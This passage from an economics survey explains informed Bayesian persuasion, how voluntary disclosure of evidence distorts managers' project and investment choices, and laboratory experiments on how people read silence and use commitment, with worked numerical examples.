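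This leads to what Hedlund calls an odd situation, in which the confident firm would like to prove what it knows before choosing a trial, but customers would rather not listen because the proof would make the trial unnecessary. Silence was the worst possible news for Grossman's apple seller, but here a firm that offers no trial leaves customers at 0.2, which is better than the 0 that follows a failed trial.

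The confident firm loses just as much when doubtful firms are rare. If only one firm in a thousand were doubtful, the others would still have to offer the same trial to distinguish themselves from it. Jiang points out a similar discontinuity when tests are costly. In *Signaling through Bayesian persuasion*, Hedlund (2024) allows for more than two states and finds that senders separate if full disclosure would lower the sender's expected payoff from any common prior.

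### A prosecutor who knows the truth

In *Interim Bayesian Persuasion*, Perez-Richet (2014) studies a sender who knows the state, chooses a test in public, and faces a receiver with two actions. If a fully revealing test is available, a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty can always win by choosing it, so all guilty defendants are convicted in every equilibrium. The share of innocent defendants convicted can be anything from 0 to 3/7, so the overall conviction rate runs from 0.3, the share of defendants who are guilty, to 0.6.

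A prosecutor who knew the truth but could only show or withhold proof won 30 percent of cases. If the same prosecutor can choose a test, he can win 60 percent. He chooses the usual test when the defendant is guilty because it is certain to win the case, and he also chooses it when the defendant is innocent because a different choice would reveal that.

Perez-Richet tries three ways of ruling out implausible equilibria, and none of them narrows the range, but an extra assumption can select either end. If we assume an outcome where neither kind of prosecutor could do better in another without the other kind doing worse, only the commitment outcome remains. If we assume instead that the prosecutor always puts winning first but also cares slightly about how sure the judge is, only full revelation remains. The judge gets 70 verdicts in 100 right under the commitment outcome and all 100 right under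 full revelation, so the prosecutor's knowledge never hurts the judge here.

Limits on which tests are available can remove the commitment payoff. Suppose every available test is equally accurate for guilty and innocent defendants, and the prosecutor chooses its accuracy. A prosecutor who doesn't know whether the defendant is guilty would choose 70 percent, the lowest accuracy that can secure a conviction, and win 42 percent of cases. One who knows the defendant is guilty would choose perfect accuracy, since any other test might clear the defendant. An innocent defendant then can't be convicted, and the overall conviction rate falls to 30 percent.

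Perez-Richet also shows that a small change in the available tests can have a large effect when the receiver starts out favorable. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.6, so the judge convicts unless the evidence changes her mind, and the law allows accuracies from 55 to 90 percent. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty is content with 55 percent, because even a result pointing to innocence leaves the posterior probability of guilt above 0.5. If the law raises the minimum to 65 percent, such a result leads to acquittal. He then prefers 90 percent, the accuracy least likely to clear a guilty defendant, and the selected equilibrium moves from the least accurate test to the most accurate.

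### More than two verdicts

Koessler and Skreta (2022), in *Informed Information Design*, use a stricter test of stability that works for any number of states, actions and receivers. They call an outcome interim optimal if no kind of sender would prefer to switch experiments when the receiver attributes the switch only to kinds that would strictly gain from it. They prove that such outcomes always exist and are all equilibria.

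When the judge chooses between two verdicts, the commitment outcome can still arise if the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty. A prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty already gets the best result he can, so if the prosecutor switched tests, the judge would infer that he knows the defendant is innocent. Koessler and Skreta find the same in a large class of problems with two actions.

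It can fail when sentences are graded. In their example, the judge can acquit, give twenty years or give thirty years. The payoffs (0, 2 and 3), the thresholds (1/3 and 2/3) and the prior (0.2) are the same as in the drug company's case with its doctors, so the commitment payoff is again 1.2. But a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty gets 2 from the commitment outcome and could get 3 by proving it.

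When the sender's payoff never falls as the receiver's belief rises, an equilibrium outcome is interim optimal if each kind of sender does at least as well as under full disclosure. The best such outcome here flags every guilty defendant and 1/8 of the innocent ones. A flag raises the judge's belief in guilt to 2/3, and the prosecutor's average payoff is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. He gets a quarter less than under commitment because of what he knows, and the judge gains from the more accurate test.

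In another version, a judge who is nearly certain of guilt orders an execution, which is worth nothing to the prosecutor, so proof of guilt no longer helps him. The commitment outcome still fails, because a prosecutor who knows the defendant is guilty would rather use the stricter test, which leaves the judge only two-thirds sure of guilt and gives the prosecutor a payoff of 3.

The commitment outcome remains an equilibrium in these examples if the judge may treat an unexpected test as proof of innocence, whatever the test finds. Koessler and Skreta reject this equilibrium because that inference is unreasonable. Perez-Richet rules the inference out by assuming that the receiver must accept conclusive evidence, the same requirement on which Dai and colleagues differed from Arieli and Stewart.

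### When expertise helps

If the sender can run any test, private knowledge cannot raise its average payoff above the commitment payoff. Alonso and Câmara (2017) show in *On the Value of Persuasion by Experts* that private knowledge can help when the sender's choice of tests is limited.

In their example, a prosecutor knows that a defendant has an offshore account in country A or country B. Both countries are equally likely, the money is equally likely to be legal or corrupt, and the judge convicts only if she is certain of guilt. The prosecutor can investigate banks in only one country. If he doesn't know where the account is, he picks the wrong country half the time and wins 25 percent of cases. If he learns the country from a private tip, he wins 50 percent. The judge gains too, since she convicts every guilty defendant.

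The tip adds nothing to what an investigation would reveal, because searching country A already shows whether the account is there. It helps him only in choosing which investigation to run. Alonso and Câmara prove a necessary and sufficient condition for private information to be of no help to any sender, whatever the two sides want. For every rule that picks a test according to the private information, some available test, or random mixture of tests, must be at least as informative as the private information and the chosen test together. No single investigation in the example is that informative.

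In their second example, expertise can help or hurt a seller, depending on which tests the seller can run. A phone retailer earns 12 on an advanced phone and 10 on either of two cheaper brands. One customer in five is best suited to the advanced phone. The others are split equally between the two cheaper brands, and half of them wouldn't find their brand worth its price. If the retailer can test for only one cheaper brand at a time, an expert salesperson who can tell which phone suits a customer raises its average profit from 5 to 7.4. If the retailer can run any test, the same expert lowers its average profit from 7.5 to 7.4.

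The loss comes from customers suited to the advanced phone, who would also be content with a cheaper one. A customer buys a cheaper phone if there is at least an 80 percent chance of being content with it. For every four customers suited to the advanced phone whom the retailer mixes in with the buyers of a cheap phone, it can therefore also sell to one unsuitable customer. Each sale brings in 10, so the retailer earns 12.5 for each of the four. An expert facing one of them would rather reveal the match and earn 12 instead of 10. The retailer might therefore prefer untrained staff. Alonso and Câmara suggest that a prosecutor might similarly avoid meeting a witness, so that the judge knows he didn't ask exploratory questions before the trial.

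### When good news is expensive to produce

A confident sender can stand out by choosing a more informative test only if that test isn't too expensive for it. In Jiang's main model, the sender draws noisy results one at a time and stops when favorable results lead or trail by a set number. Favorable and unfavorable results may cost different amounts. If the sender's belief in the good state is μ, the cost of the whole test is

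μ × C_g × D_g + (1 − μ) × C_b × D_b

Here D_g and D_b measure how strongly the test tends to favor the true state when that state is good or bad, and C_g and C_b are the costs of good and bad news. Certainty would have infinite cost. A confident sender has a high μ, so it expects to incur more of the cost of good news.

In drug trials, bad news may cost more than good news, because the company must give existing drugs to patients who don't recover. If good news isn't much more expensive than bad, the D1 criterion selects a single outcome, in which no two senders run the same informative test. Of the senders that run informative tests, all but the least confident may have to use a more informative test than they would if the receiver knew their private news.

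With prototypes, good news can instead cost more than bad news, for example if an entrepreneur pays engineers a bonus for each feature that works. If good news is expensive enough, a confident sender no longer wants to pay for a more informative test, and all kinds of sender may choose the same test. In some of these equilibria, the receiver learns less than she would from an uninformed sender. The difference in cost has to be large. By Jiang's formula, if C_b is 0.1 on a scale where winning is worth 1, C_g must be above about 0.59.

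The receiver's payoff is the same in the outcomes Jiang compares, because a favorable result leaves her barely willing to act. She benefits from better information only if she can commit to a higher standard, as a drug regulator might under the law. Under such a standard, the sender's private knowledge can help the receiver if bad news is more expensive than good news, and hurt her if good news is more expensive. Jiang concludes that investors in new companies have good reason to consult outside experts.

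When tests are costly, private news has a benefit it didn't have when they were free, because it gives the sender information he doesn't have to buy. The earlier prosecutor, whose test cost nine times the variance of the posterior, netted 0.16 without private news. If he and the judge both learned whether the probability of guilt was 0.2 or 0.4, he would net 0.01 or 0.49, an average of 0.25. If he alone learned it, he might have to give up some or all of that gain to distinguish himself from a prosecutor who had learned that the probability was 0.2.

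## How the prospect of disclosure distorts real decisions

The owner who secretly chose a test for his firm could change what investors believed about it, but not what it was worth. A manager who secretly chooses a project is also tempted to impress investors, but choosing a project for that reason can make the firm worth less.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018), in *Disclosure and Choice*, study this problem. The game runs as follows:

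1. A manager chooses one of several projects, each with its own range of possible outcomes. Investors don't see his choice.
2. With probability q, he receives proof of exactly how the project turned out. He may show it or withhold it. Otherwise he has nothing to show.
3. Investors estimate the outcome from what he shows them, and the estimate sets the share price.
4. Everyone learns the true outcome.

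The manager's payoff is

αx + (1 − α)b

Here x is the true outcome, b is the investors' estimate, and α is the weight he puts on x. A manager has a payoff like this if his pay depends on both this year's share price and the firm's eventual profits. So does a politician who cares about voters but faces an election before they can judge her policy.

### Choosing the worse project

Suppose a safe project always yields 10, while a risky one yields 0 or 16 with equal probability, averaging 8. The manager has proof half the time and cares only about the investors' estimate, so α is 0.

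If investors expect the safe project, they assume it is worth 10 when the manager discloses nothing. A manager who secretly switches to the risky project can disclose an outcome of 16 if he can prove it, and otherwise stay silent. He gets 16 a quarter of the time and 10 the rest, for an average of 11.5.

If investors expect the risky project, they know that silence may hide a failure. Half the time he has no proof, and the project is worth 8 on average. A quarter of the time he has proof of a 0 and hides it. Silence therefore means (0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = 5.33. His average payoffs are:

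| Project investors expect | Their estimate after silence | If he chooses safe | If he chooses risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| Risky | 5.33 | 7.67 | 8 |

He prefers the risky project in both cases, and would still prefer it if investors were unsure what to expect. In the only equilibrium, he chooses the risky project and gets 8. Investors anticipate this and pay a fair price, so he bears the whole loss of 2. He would do better if he could commit to the safe project.

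The temptation is weaker if he also cares about the true outcome. In this example, he always chooses the risky project when α is below 1/7, always chooses the safe one when α is above 3/7, and chooses at random in between.

Requiring the manager to show any proof he has would solve the problem. He would then get 10 from proof of the safe project's outcome and an average of 8 from proof of the risky project's outcome. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the manager chooses the project with the highest average outcome whenever the chance that investors see the outcome doesn't depend on how good it is. The exception is when investors have no chance of seeing the outcome and the manager cares only about their estimate of it, because his choice then makes no difference to him. The manager therefore loses by being free to withhold proof, unlike the prosecutor who tested in public.

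### Why the freedom to hide encourages risk

When the manager has proof, he gets the higher of the true outcome and the investors' estimate after silence. This works like a financial option. He benefits fully from a very good outcome, but a very bad one leaves him no worse off than a mildly disappointing one. A wider spread of outcomes therefore makes the option more valuable, even if the average stays the same.

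Ben-Porath and colleagues call one project strongly riskier than another if both have the same average outcome but the first has a larger average shortfall below every level between the worst and best outcomes. They prove that the manager never chooses the safer of two such projects, provided that:

- he puts some weight on the investors' estimate;
- he sometimes has proof and sometimes doesn't;
- all the available projects have the same best and worst possible outcomes.

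His preference is strict, so he will also accept a slightly lower average in exchange for more risk.

Even a tiny chance of having proof can distort a manager's choice of project. If he cares only about investors' estimate of the project's value, his choice affects his payoff only when he has proof, so he chooses as if he will have it. Suppose he has proof 1 percent of the time and can choose a project that has a 1 percent chance of yielding 800 and otherwise yields nothing, for an average of 8. If investors expect him to choose this project, he will do so even when another would yield 15.8 for certain.

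This is close to the worst that can happen. The manager's equilibrium payoff is always at least the following share of the best project's average outcome:

[α + (1 − α)q] / [α + (1 − α)q(2 − q)]

When α is 0, the guaranteed share of the best payoff simplifies to 1 / (2 − q), which is at least one half. In the first example, he is guaranteed two-thirds and gets 80 percent. When α is 1/4, he always gets at least 75 percent.

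To see where the one-half comes from, suppose a manager cares only about the estimate and always chooses the same project. When he has proof, his average payoff is at most the project's average outcome plus the estimate after silence. Silence never raises the estimate, so the estimate after silence is at most the project's average, and his average payoff is at most twice that. If he had chosen the best project instead, his average payoff with proof would be at least that project's average outcome. So if he prefers the project he chose, its average outcome must be at least half that of the best one.

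The bound assumes that no project can yield less than zero. If a project can lose money, the bound applies to the manager's payoff measured from the worst possible outcome, so he can end up with much less than half of the best payoff.

The first example also depends on proof being exact. Suppose the evidence is slightly noisy and investors are certain that he chose the safe project. If he shows them a reading of 16, they will conclude that it is wrong, because they think 10 is the only possible outcome. He then gains nothing by switching, so choosing the safe project is an equilibrium. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that this problem disappears if every project has the same set of possible outcomes. Investors then believe sufficiently accurate evidence, so a little noise makes little difference.

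### When the manager also has to make later decisions

Managers often learn how a project is going while they can still adjust it. *The Effect of Voluntary Disclosure on Investment Inefficiency* (Guttman and Meng, 2021) extends the problem to include this learning. A carmaker, for example, might choose between electric cars and hybrids, then learn more about the technology and the market before deciding how much to invest. If the manager doesn't learn more, he has to guess the right amount. A bad guess is more likely to be expensive if he chose the riskier project.

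Suppose both projects are worth 10 on average with the right investment, but guessing reduces that value by an average of 1 for the safer project and 3 for the riskier one. If the manager has a 50% chance of learning what he needs to know, the safer project is worth 9.5 and the riskier one 8.5. A manager who had committed to disclose everything would choose the safer project, but one who can withhold bad news may choose the riskier one because the option to hide is worth more there.

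Guttman and Meng find that the manager is more likely to choose the riskier project if he cares more about the short-term share price. He is also more likely to choose it if he is better informed, but the mistake then loses less value. In the example, if the manager learns what he needs to know 90 percent of the time, the riskier project would be worth 9.7 and the other 9.9, so choosing the riskier one would lose only 0.2. Better information can therefore increase or reduce the total loss.

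The manager also spends too much on becoming informed, as in the earlier models of hidden testing.

Paying the manager only for the eventual outcome would remove the distortion, but Ben-Porath and colleagues doubt that firms can always do this. He needs income before the outcome is known, and it would be hard to make him pay it back. Shareholders who may want to sell early also benefit when he discloses good news, so they would be tempted to renegotiate his contract to reward him for it. He would expect this when he chose the project.

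### When a challenger can disclose too

A politician can hide bad results, but her opponent may find and publish them. Ben-Porath and colleagues add a challenger who wants the estimate of the outcome to be low and may also receive proof of what it was. The challenger discloses bad outcomes and hides good ones.

In the first example, the manager has proof half the time. If a challenger may independently have it too, the equilibrium changes as follows:

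| How often the challenger has proof | Manager's choice | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Risky | 8 |
| 25 percent | Each project half the time | 9 |
| 30 percent or more | Safe | 10 |

If the challenger is as likely to have proof as the manager, the manager chooses the best project whatever the alternatives. The manager discloses good outcomes when he has proof, and the challenger does the same with bad ones. Investors are therefore equally likely to see the outcome whether it is good or bad, as they would be under a duty to disclose.

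If the challenger has better access to proof, the manager can become too cautious. Suppose success on the risky project is worth 24 instead of 16, which raises its average to 12 and makes it the better project. Only the challenger can get proof, and does so half the time. If investors expect the risky project, they take silence as good news and estimate the outcome at 16. The manager would then get 12 on average from the risky project but 13 from the safe one, so he would switch. If investors expect the safe project, he gets 10 from it and only 7.5 on average from the risky one. He therefore chooses the safe project, even though it is worth 2 less on average.

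Too much caution can reduce the payoff more than too much risk can. When the manager cares only about the estimate and the challenger has better access, the share of the best payoff he is guaranteed is only his chance of having proof divided by the challenger's. If he never has proof, he is guaranteed nothing. For example, suppose he never has proof, the challenger always does, and he can choose a project that yields 1 for certain or one that yields 0 or 100 with equal chance. If investors expect the first project, they take silence to mean 1. The challenger would hide a 100 and reveal a 0, so switching to the second project would give the manager an average estimate of only 0.5.

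Unraveling doesn't prevent this. Investors know that the challenger has proof, but they don't suspect that silence hides a 100, because they think the manager chose a project that can't yield one. In another, better equilibrium, investors expect the second project and take silence to mean 100.

For politicians, Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest giving the incumbent and the challenger equal access to information, which they think a free press can help maintain. But if the challenger already knows more than the incumbent, giving the challenger even better information can make the incumbent's choices worse.

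### Favoring successes that are easy to prove or hard to achieve

Projects can also differ in how often they produce proof. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that if two projects have the same uncertain outcomes, the manager never chooses the one that is less likely to produce proof. He may also choose a much less valuable project because it produces proof. Suppose one project yields 10 but never produces proof, while another yields 0 or 2 with equal chance and always produces proof. If investors expect him to choose the second, they assume the outcome is 0 when he shows no proof. They would therefore value the first project at 0, so if he cares only about their estimate, he chooses the second, for which it averages 1. There is also an equilibrium in which he chooses the first and investors value it at 10.

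If he had a duty to disclose, he would again choose the project with the better average, because investors who know that he can't withhold proof have no reason to treat missing proof as a sign of failure.

The manager can also favor goals that are hard to achieve. Suppose a politician chooses between two policies, each of which may succeed or fail on the economy and, separately, in foreign affairs. She has a 50 percent chance of having proof on each issue and shows only successes. The policies have these chances of success:

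| | Economy | Foreign affairs | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Second policy | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

If the politician cares only about what voters believe, she chooses the second policy. Voters think economic success is fairly likely, so when she says nothing about the economy, they still put the probability of success at 0.48. When she says nothing about foreign affairs, they put the probability of success there at only 0.18. Proof of success in foreign affairs therefore changes their minds more, and she gives up some of her chance of economic success to pursue it. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this "hitting for the fences," a baseball phrase for trying to hit a home run.

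### When disclosure itself distorts investment

A duty to disclose prevented the previous distortions because the proof, when there was any, covered everything that mattered. But companies can usually prove only part of what matters. They can document this quarter's earnings, but not the future value of well-trained staff or satisfied customers. Economists call information that can be proved "hard" and the rest "soft".

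Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) show in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft* that disclosing hard information can reduce investment, even if the company has committed to a disclosure policy in advance. A simplified version of their model leaves out the informed trader whose orders affect the share price. A firm is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad firm is worth 40, and a good firm is worth 100, plus up to 20 more if it invests in things like staff training. A bad firm always has low earnings, and a good firm's chance of low earnings is the square of the fraction it invests. Investors see neither the firm's type nor its investment, and the manager cares equally about the share price and the firm's eventual value.

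If the firm doesn't disclose earnings, the share price doesn't depend on what the manager does, so he invests fully. This adds 20 to the value of a good firm. If the firm always discloses earnings exactly, low earnings make it look bad, and its share price is about 62 lower than with high earnings. To avoid this, the manager of a good firm invests only 16 percent of the possible amount, which adds about 3 to its value.

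The manager would invest fully if investors could also see the firm's long-term value, but partial information can lead to worse decisions than none. Because he isn't hiding anything, a duty to disclose doesn't remove this distortion, though it does remove the excessive risk-taking in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model.

More precise earnings reports still make funding cheaper. Shareholders who might have to sell in a hurry risk losing money to better-informed traders, so they demand a larger stake in return for their funding. More precise reports reduce this risk. Edmans and colleagues find that a firm should report precisely if its investment opportunities are weak, because it loses little by passing them up, or very strong, because the manager will invest anyway. Firms with opportunities in between should report less precisely.

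Such a firm may be unable to keep a promise to report less. If its earnings turn out high, the manager will want to prove it, and unraveling then leads every firm to report as precisely as it can. The firm therefore needs a way to commit to hiding evidence it would rather reveal, which is the opposite of the prosecutor's problem. Edmans and colleagues argue that the government could help by capping how much firms disclose.

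*The Real Costs of Disclosure* (Edmans, Heinle and Huang, 2013 draft) gives two reasons to be cautious about caps on disclosure. The best level of disclosure differs between firms, while regulations usually apply to all of them. A regulator might also care more about protecting small investors from losses than about investment, and would then want more disclosure.

Some companies have tried to limit disclosure themselves. When Google first sold shares to the public, it said it wouldn't give earnings forecasts because they would encourage short-term thinking. Porsche lost its place in a German stock index in 2001 because it refused to publish quarterly reports. The 2013 draft also cites a 2005 survey in which 78 percent of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets, and a 2007 study in which firms that issued quarterly earnings forecasts spent less on research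 and development. The survey shows that earnings targets matter to managers, but not that disclosure rules cause this. The firms in the second study chose to issue forecasts, so they may have differed from other firms in ways that also affected their research spending.

The effect of mandatory disclosure also depends on what firms must disclose. *Dynamic effects of information disclosure on investment efficiency* finds that more precise information about a firm's future capital stock always makes its investment more efficient, because its current owners have less reason to underinvest.

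Investors can also influence managers by doing their own research. Xue (2025), in *Investors' information acquisition and the manager's value-risk tradeoff*, finds that when information becomes cheaper for investors to gather, the manager puts more effort into reducing the variance of the firm's cash flow and less into raising its average. Under some conditions, cheaper information also lowers the share price. The manager here takes too little risk, rather than too much as when the manager alone controls the evidence.

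### When the chance to prove success encourages investment

A manager who cared only about the share price would have no reason to try to improve his firm if investors could never learn whether he had succeeded. In *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency*, Lee and Marinovic (2023) study a manager who chooses how much to invest, whether to look for evidence and what to disclose. The published version is Lee and Marinovic (2025), *Dynamic Information Acquisition, Investment, and Disclosure*.

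At the start, the manager secretly invests to raise the probability that the firm is good. Evidence about the firm may then arrive by chance, and he can pay to make it arrive sooner. He discloses good news at once but never volunteers bad news. The longer he is silent, the more investors suspect he is hiding something, so the share price falls. Once it falls far enough below what he thinks the firm is worth, he starts paying to look for evidence.

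For example, suppose investors start out 85 percent sure that the firm is good, and evidence arrives at a rate of 0.1 a year. After five years of silence, they are 77 percent sure. If they thought he had raised the rate to 0.35 by looking for evidence the whole time, they would be only 50 percent sure. Their suspicion makes evidence more valuable to him, even though he will disclose it only if it is good.

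Lee and Marinovic find that the manager invests more when looking for evidence is more effective, because he has a better chance of proving that the investment worked. But he may spend too much on the search.

Gathering evidence can also take resources away from investment. In Migrow and Severinov's *Investment and Information Acquisition* (2020), an agent who wants to persuade someone spends too much on information and too little on productive work, even though productive work uses the resources more efficiently and makes persuasion more likely to succeed. In Lee and Marinovic's model, the manager sets spending on search and investment separately, so searching doesn't directly use up money for investment.

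In the 2023 working paper, Lee and Marinovic also consider deadlines at which the manager must disclose everything he has learned. Like the earlier duties to report, these deadlines make him search less for evidence, and he stops searching shortly before each one. This saves money but can also reduce investment, because he is less likely to find proof that the investment worked. When investment is expensive, however, deadlines can both lower search costs and increase investment.

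*Moral Hazard and the Corporate Information Environment* (Luo, 2022) makes a stronger case for letting managers withhold bad news. In its model, the manager can get a project only by putting in effort. Suppose effort gives him a 50% chance of getting a project, which is equally likely to add 10 to the firm's value or subtract 6, so a project adds 2 on average. If he gets one, he also gets proof of how it turned out. Otherwise, the firm's value stays the same and he has nothing to disclose.

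When a manager must disclose the outcome of any project, investors know that silence means there is no project. Having a project therefore raises the share price by 2 on average. If the manager may stay silent about a failure, silence could mean either that there is no project or that it failed. Investors then respond to silence by lowering the share price by 2, since (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × −6) / 0.75 = −2. With a project, the price rises by 10 if it succeeds and falls by 2 if it fails and the manager stays silent, for an average gain of 4. Without a project, the price falls by 2. Having a project is now worth 6 more than not having one, three times the difference under mandatory disclosure.

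Luo proves that full freedom to withhold gives the manager the strongest possible incentive for effort, as long as his pay always rises with the firm's market value. With that freedom, he loses less pay if he fails and more if he has nothing to show. The firm's board wants as much effort as possible in this model because it ignores the burden of that effort on the manager. If it took that burden into account, it might prefer a weaker incentive.

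The same freedom would also tempt the manager to choose a riskier project with a lower average. Luo therefore looks for the rule that produces the most effort while still leading the manager to choose the right project. Under some common assumptions about the possible outcomes, the best rule requires him to disclose news of large potential losses and lets him hide smaller ones. This rule may also be easier to enforce than a cap on disclosure. Luo argues that investors can sue a manager for hiding relevant information, so a board can make him disclose bad news, but it can't make him withhold good news.

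In the first example, where the safe project yields 10 and the risky one yields 0 or 16, a duty to disclose only complete failures would be enough to make the manager choose the safe project. If investors expected that choice, switching to the risky project would give him 9 on average, less than the safe project's 10. Without the duty, switching would give him 11.5.

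## What laboratory experiments with people show

The argument that a public test can replace commitment has three steps: the prosecutor chooses to stay partly ignorant, he shows the judge every flag, and she interprets his silence correctly. Experiments have tested versions of all three, mostly in separate games.

### How people interpret silence

In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015), Jin, Luca and Martin tested unraveling with 324 people, most of them undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round a computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender saw it and could report it truthfully or say nothing, and the receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses. In theory, senders report every number except perhaps a 1, and receivers take silence to mean 1.

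Senders reported about 95 percent of 5s, 94 percent of 4s and 81 percent of 3s, but only 45 percent of 2s and 11 percent of 1s. Overall, they stayed silent in 35 percent of rounds. They seldom hid their best news, which supports the assumption that the prosecutor will show a flag when he has one.

Unraveling stopped early because receivers thought too well of silence:

| Group | Average guess after silence, first 15 rounds | True average | Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | True average |
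|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles, no feedback | 2.33 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.59 |
| Changing roles, no feedback | 2.46 | 1.88 | 2.09 | 1.67 |
| Changing roles, feedback | 2.19 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Senders understood this. With fixed roles, they believed that receivers guessed 2.27 on average after silence, and the true average over all 45 rounds was 2.24. Receivers who saw a reported 2 guessed 2.20 on average, so a sender lost nothing by hiding a 2. Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders reported 27 percent of 2s, but senders actually reported 42 percent, so receivers overestimated how often silence hid a middling number. They still made this mistake when they took turns as the sender.

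Some subjects got feedback after each round, learning the true number even if the sender had withheld it. By the last 15 rounds, their guesses when the sender stayed silent were almost exactly right. Paying receivers ten times as much for one extra decision made no significant difference, and neither did showing people how often senders in their session had reported each number. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), the published version, also concludes that many receivers are too trusting unless they get repeated feedback.

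Few receivers outside the laboratory get feedback like this. A diner who sees no hygiene grade in a restaurant's window, for example, seldom learns what the grade was.

### Who gains when receivers trust silence

Senders benefit from receivers' mistakes. With fixed roles, guesses averaged 3.13 over all rounds, while the actual numbers averaged 3.00. Rational receivers could guess wrong in individual rounds, but their guesses would still average 3.00. Guessing too high therefore lets a sender get more than the upper limit that holds with rational receivers, but it doesn't undermine the payoff the sender can guarantee itself with a public test.

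Whether the sender can exploit the mistake depends on what the receiver would do with no information. A judge who infers nothing from silence keeps her prior belief of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and acquits, as a skeptical judge would, so the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of cases with his public test.

The fund adviser can earn more than her commitment payoff of 2.25 if the client treats silence as no news. She earns 2 for a small investment, which the client makes once his posterior reaches 0.4, and 3 for a large one, which he makes once it reaches 0.8. After silence, he stays at the prior of 0.5 and makes a small investment. The adviser can therefore publicly choose a test that leaves the posterior at 0 or 0.8. She shows the favorable result, which occurs 62.5 percent of the time, and otherwise says nothing, earning 0.625 × 3 + 0.375 × 2 = 2.625. She prefers this test when more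 than half of her clients treat silence this way.

A duty to report would now matter, because it would bring the adviser back to 2.25, but it wouldn't help the client. Under both tests he invests at least a small amount in every fund, and he is only just willing to invest more after a favorable result, so his average payoff is the same. He misses the benefit of the better test. If he read silence correctly, he would avoid the 37.5 percent of funds that are certain to be bad, although the adviser would then go back to the other test.

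Sometimes senders with different findings each want to pass for the other, a cycle that leaves the receiver with no skeptical way to read a vague answer. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018), in *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, tested games with and without such cycles in which senders could answer vaguely. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, and the others were vague. Senders did better, and receivers worse, in games with cycles. This fits the theory's reliance on a worst-case reading, although a model of limited strategic reasoning matched the behavior better than equilibrium play did.

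### Senders who make no use of commitment

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested whether senders take advantage of being able to bind themselves. Their game is close to the courtroom example. A computer draws one ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the guess is red. Each round has three stages:

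1. The sender announces a plan, giving the probability of each message ("red," "blue" or a blank) for each color of ball. The receiver sees the plan.
2. The sender sees the ball and may privately revise the plan.
3. The receiver gets a message and guesses. The message follows the announced plan with a known probability, and otherwise follows the revised one.

That probability, which measures how committed the sender is, was 20, 80 or 100 percent. Senders could say anything in half the treatments, while in the other half their messages were verifiable. A sender could then send a blank message but could not call a blue ball red. Each of the 384 participants, all New York University undergraduates, played 25 rounds of a single treatment.

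With full commitment, the sender's best plan leads to the same guesses whether or not messages are verifiable. A sender who can say anything says "red" for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender with verifiable messages sends a blank for those same balls and proves that the other blue balls are blue, which is the plan the informed prosecutor couldn't carry out. The ball has a 50 percent chance of being red after "red" in the first case and after a blank in the second.

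Without commitment the two rules pull apart. Verifiable messages unravel and reveal everything, while unverifiable ones reveal nothing. Commitment should therefore reduce information when messages are verifiable and increase it when they aren't. Fréchette and colleagues measured information by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make, using the last ten rounds:

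| Chance that the announced plan applies | Verifiable, predicted | Verifiable, observed | Unverifiable, predicted | Unverifiable, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 80 percent | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 100 percent | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Both changes go in the predicted direction. But with verifiable messages, the fall is only about a quarter of what the theory predicts, and with full commitment, the two rules lead to very different results, although the theory predicts the same result for both.

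The main reason seems to be a group of senders whom Fréchette and colleagues call commitment blind. They announce the plan they would follow if they had no commitment. When messages were unverifiable and the plan applied 80 percent of the time, 30 percent of senders' strategies were to say "red" whatever the ball, both in the announced plan and in the revision. Receivers can see that such a plan reveals nothing about the ball, so it persuades nobody. When messages were verifiable, 33 percent of strategies were to prove every red ball and send a blank for every blue one, which always reveals the ball's color. The experiment can't show whether these senders misunderstood commitment, misjudged receivers or found the first stage too complicated.

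This weakens the claim that senders will exploit chosen ignorance. By the theorem, a good public test is available to the prosecutor, but a sender who can't see the use of an informative plan might not choose an informative test either. There is one reason to expect senders to do better with a public test than in the verifiable treatments. The best plan in those treatments required them to hide good news, and only 23 percent of strategies came close to the predicted one, compared with 46 percent when messages were unverifiable. With a public test, the prosecutor just shows good news when he gets it. Senders did this almost perfectly once they knew the color of the ball, and the measure of information was 0.99 in the revision stage with verifiable messages.

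Receivers were less of a problem. They paid more attention to the announced plan when it was more likely to apply. With full commitment, they trusted a blank about as much as the word "red" when both implied the same probability. This differs from what Jin and colleagues found, perhaps because these receivers could see the sender's plan for sending blanks instead of having to guess it.

But receivers didn't switch sharply from blue to red at a probability of one half, so a test that only just justifies a conviction is riskier than in theory. A sender facing these receivers would have done best with a somewhat more informative plan than the theoretical optimum, with a correlation of 0.60 when messages were unverifiable and 0.75 when they were verifiable. Hiding some information still paid better than revealing everything, and revealing everything paid better than revealing nothing.

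### Showing the best of many results

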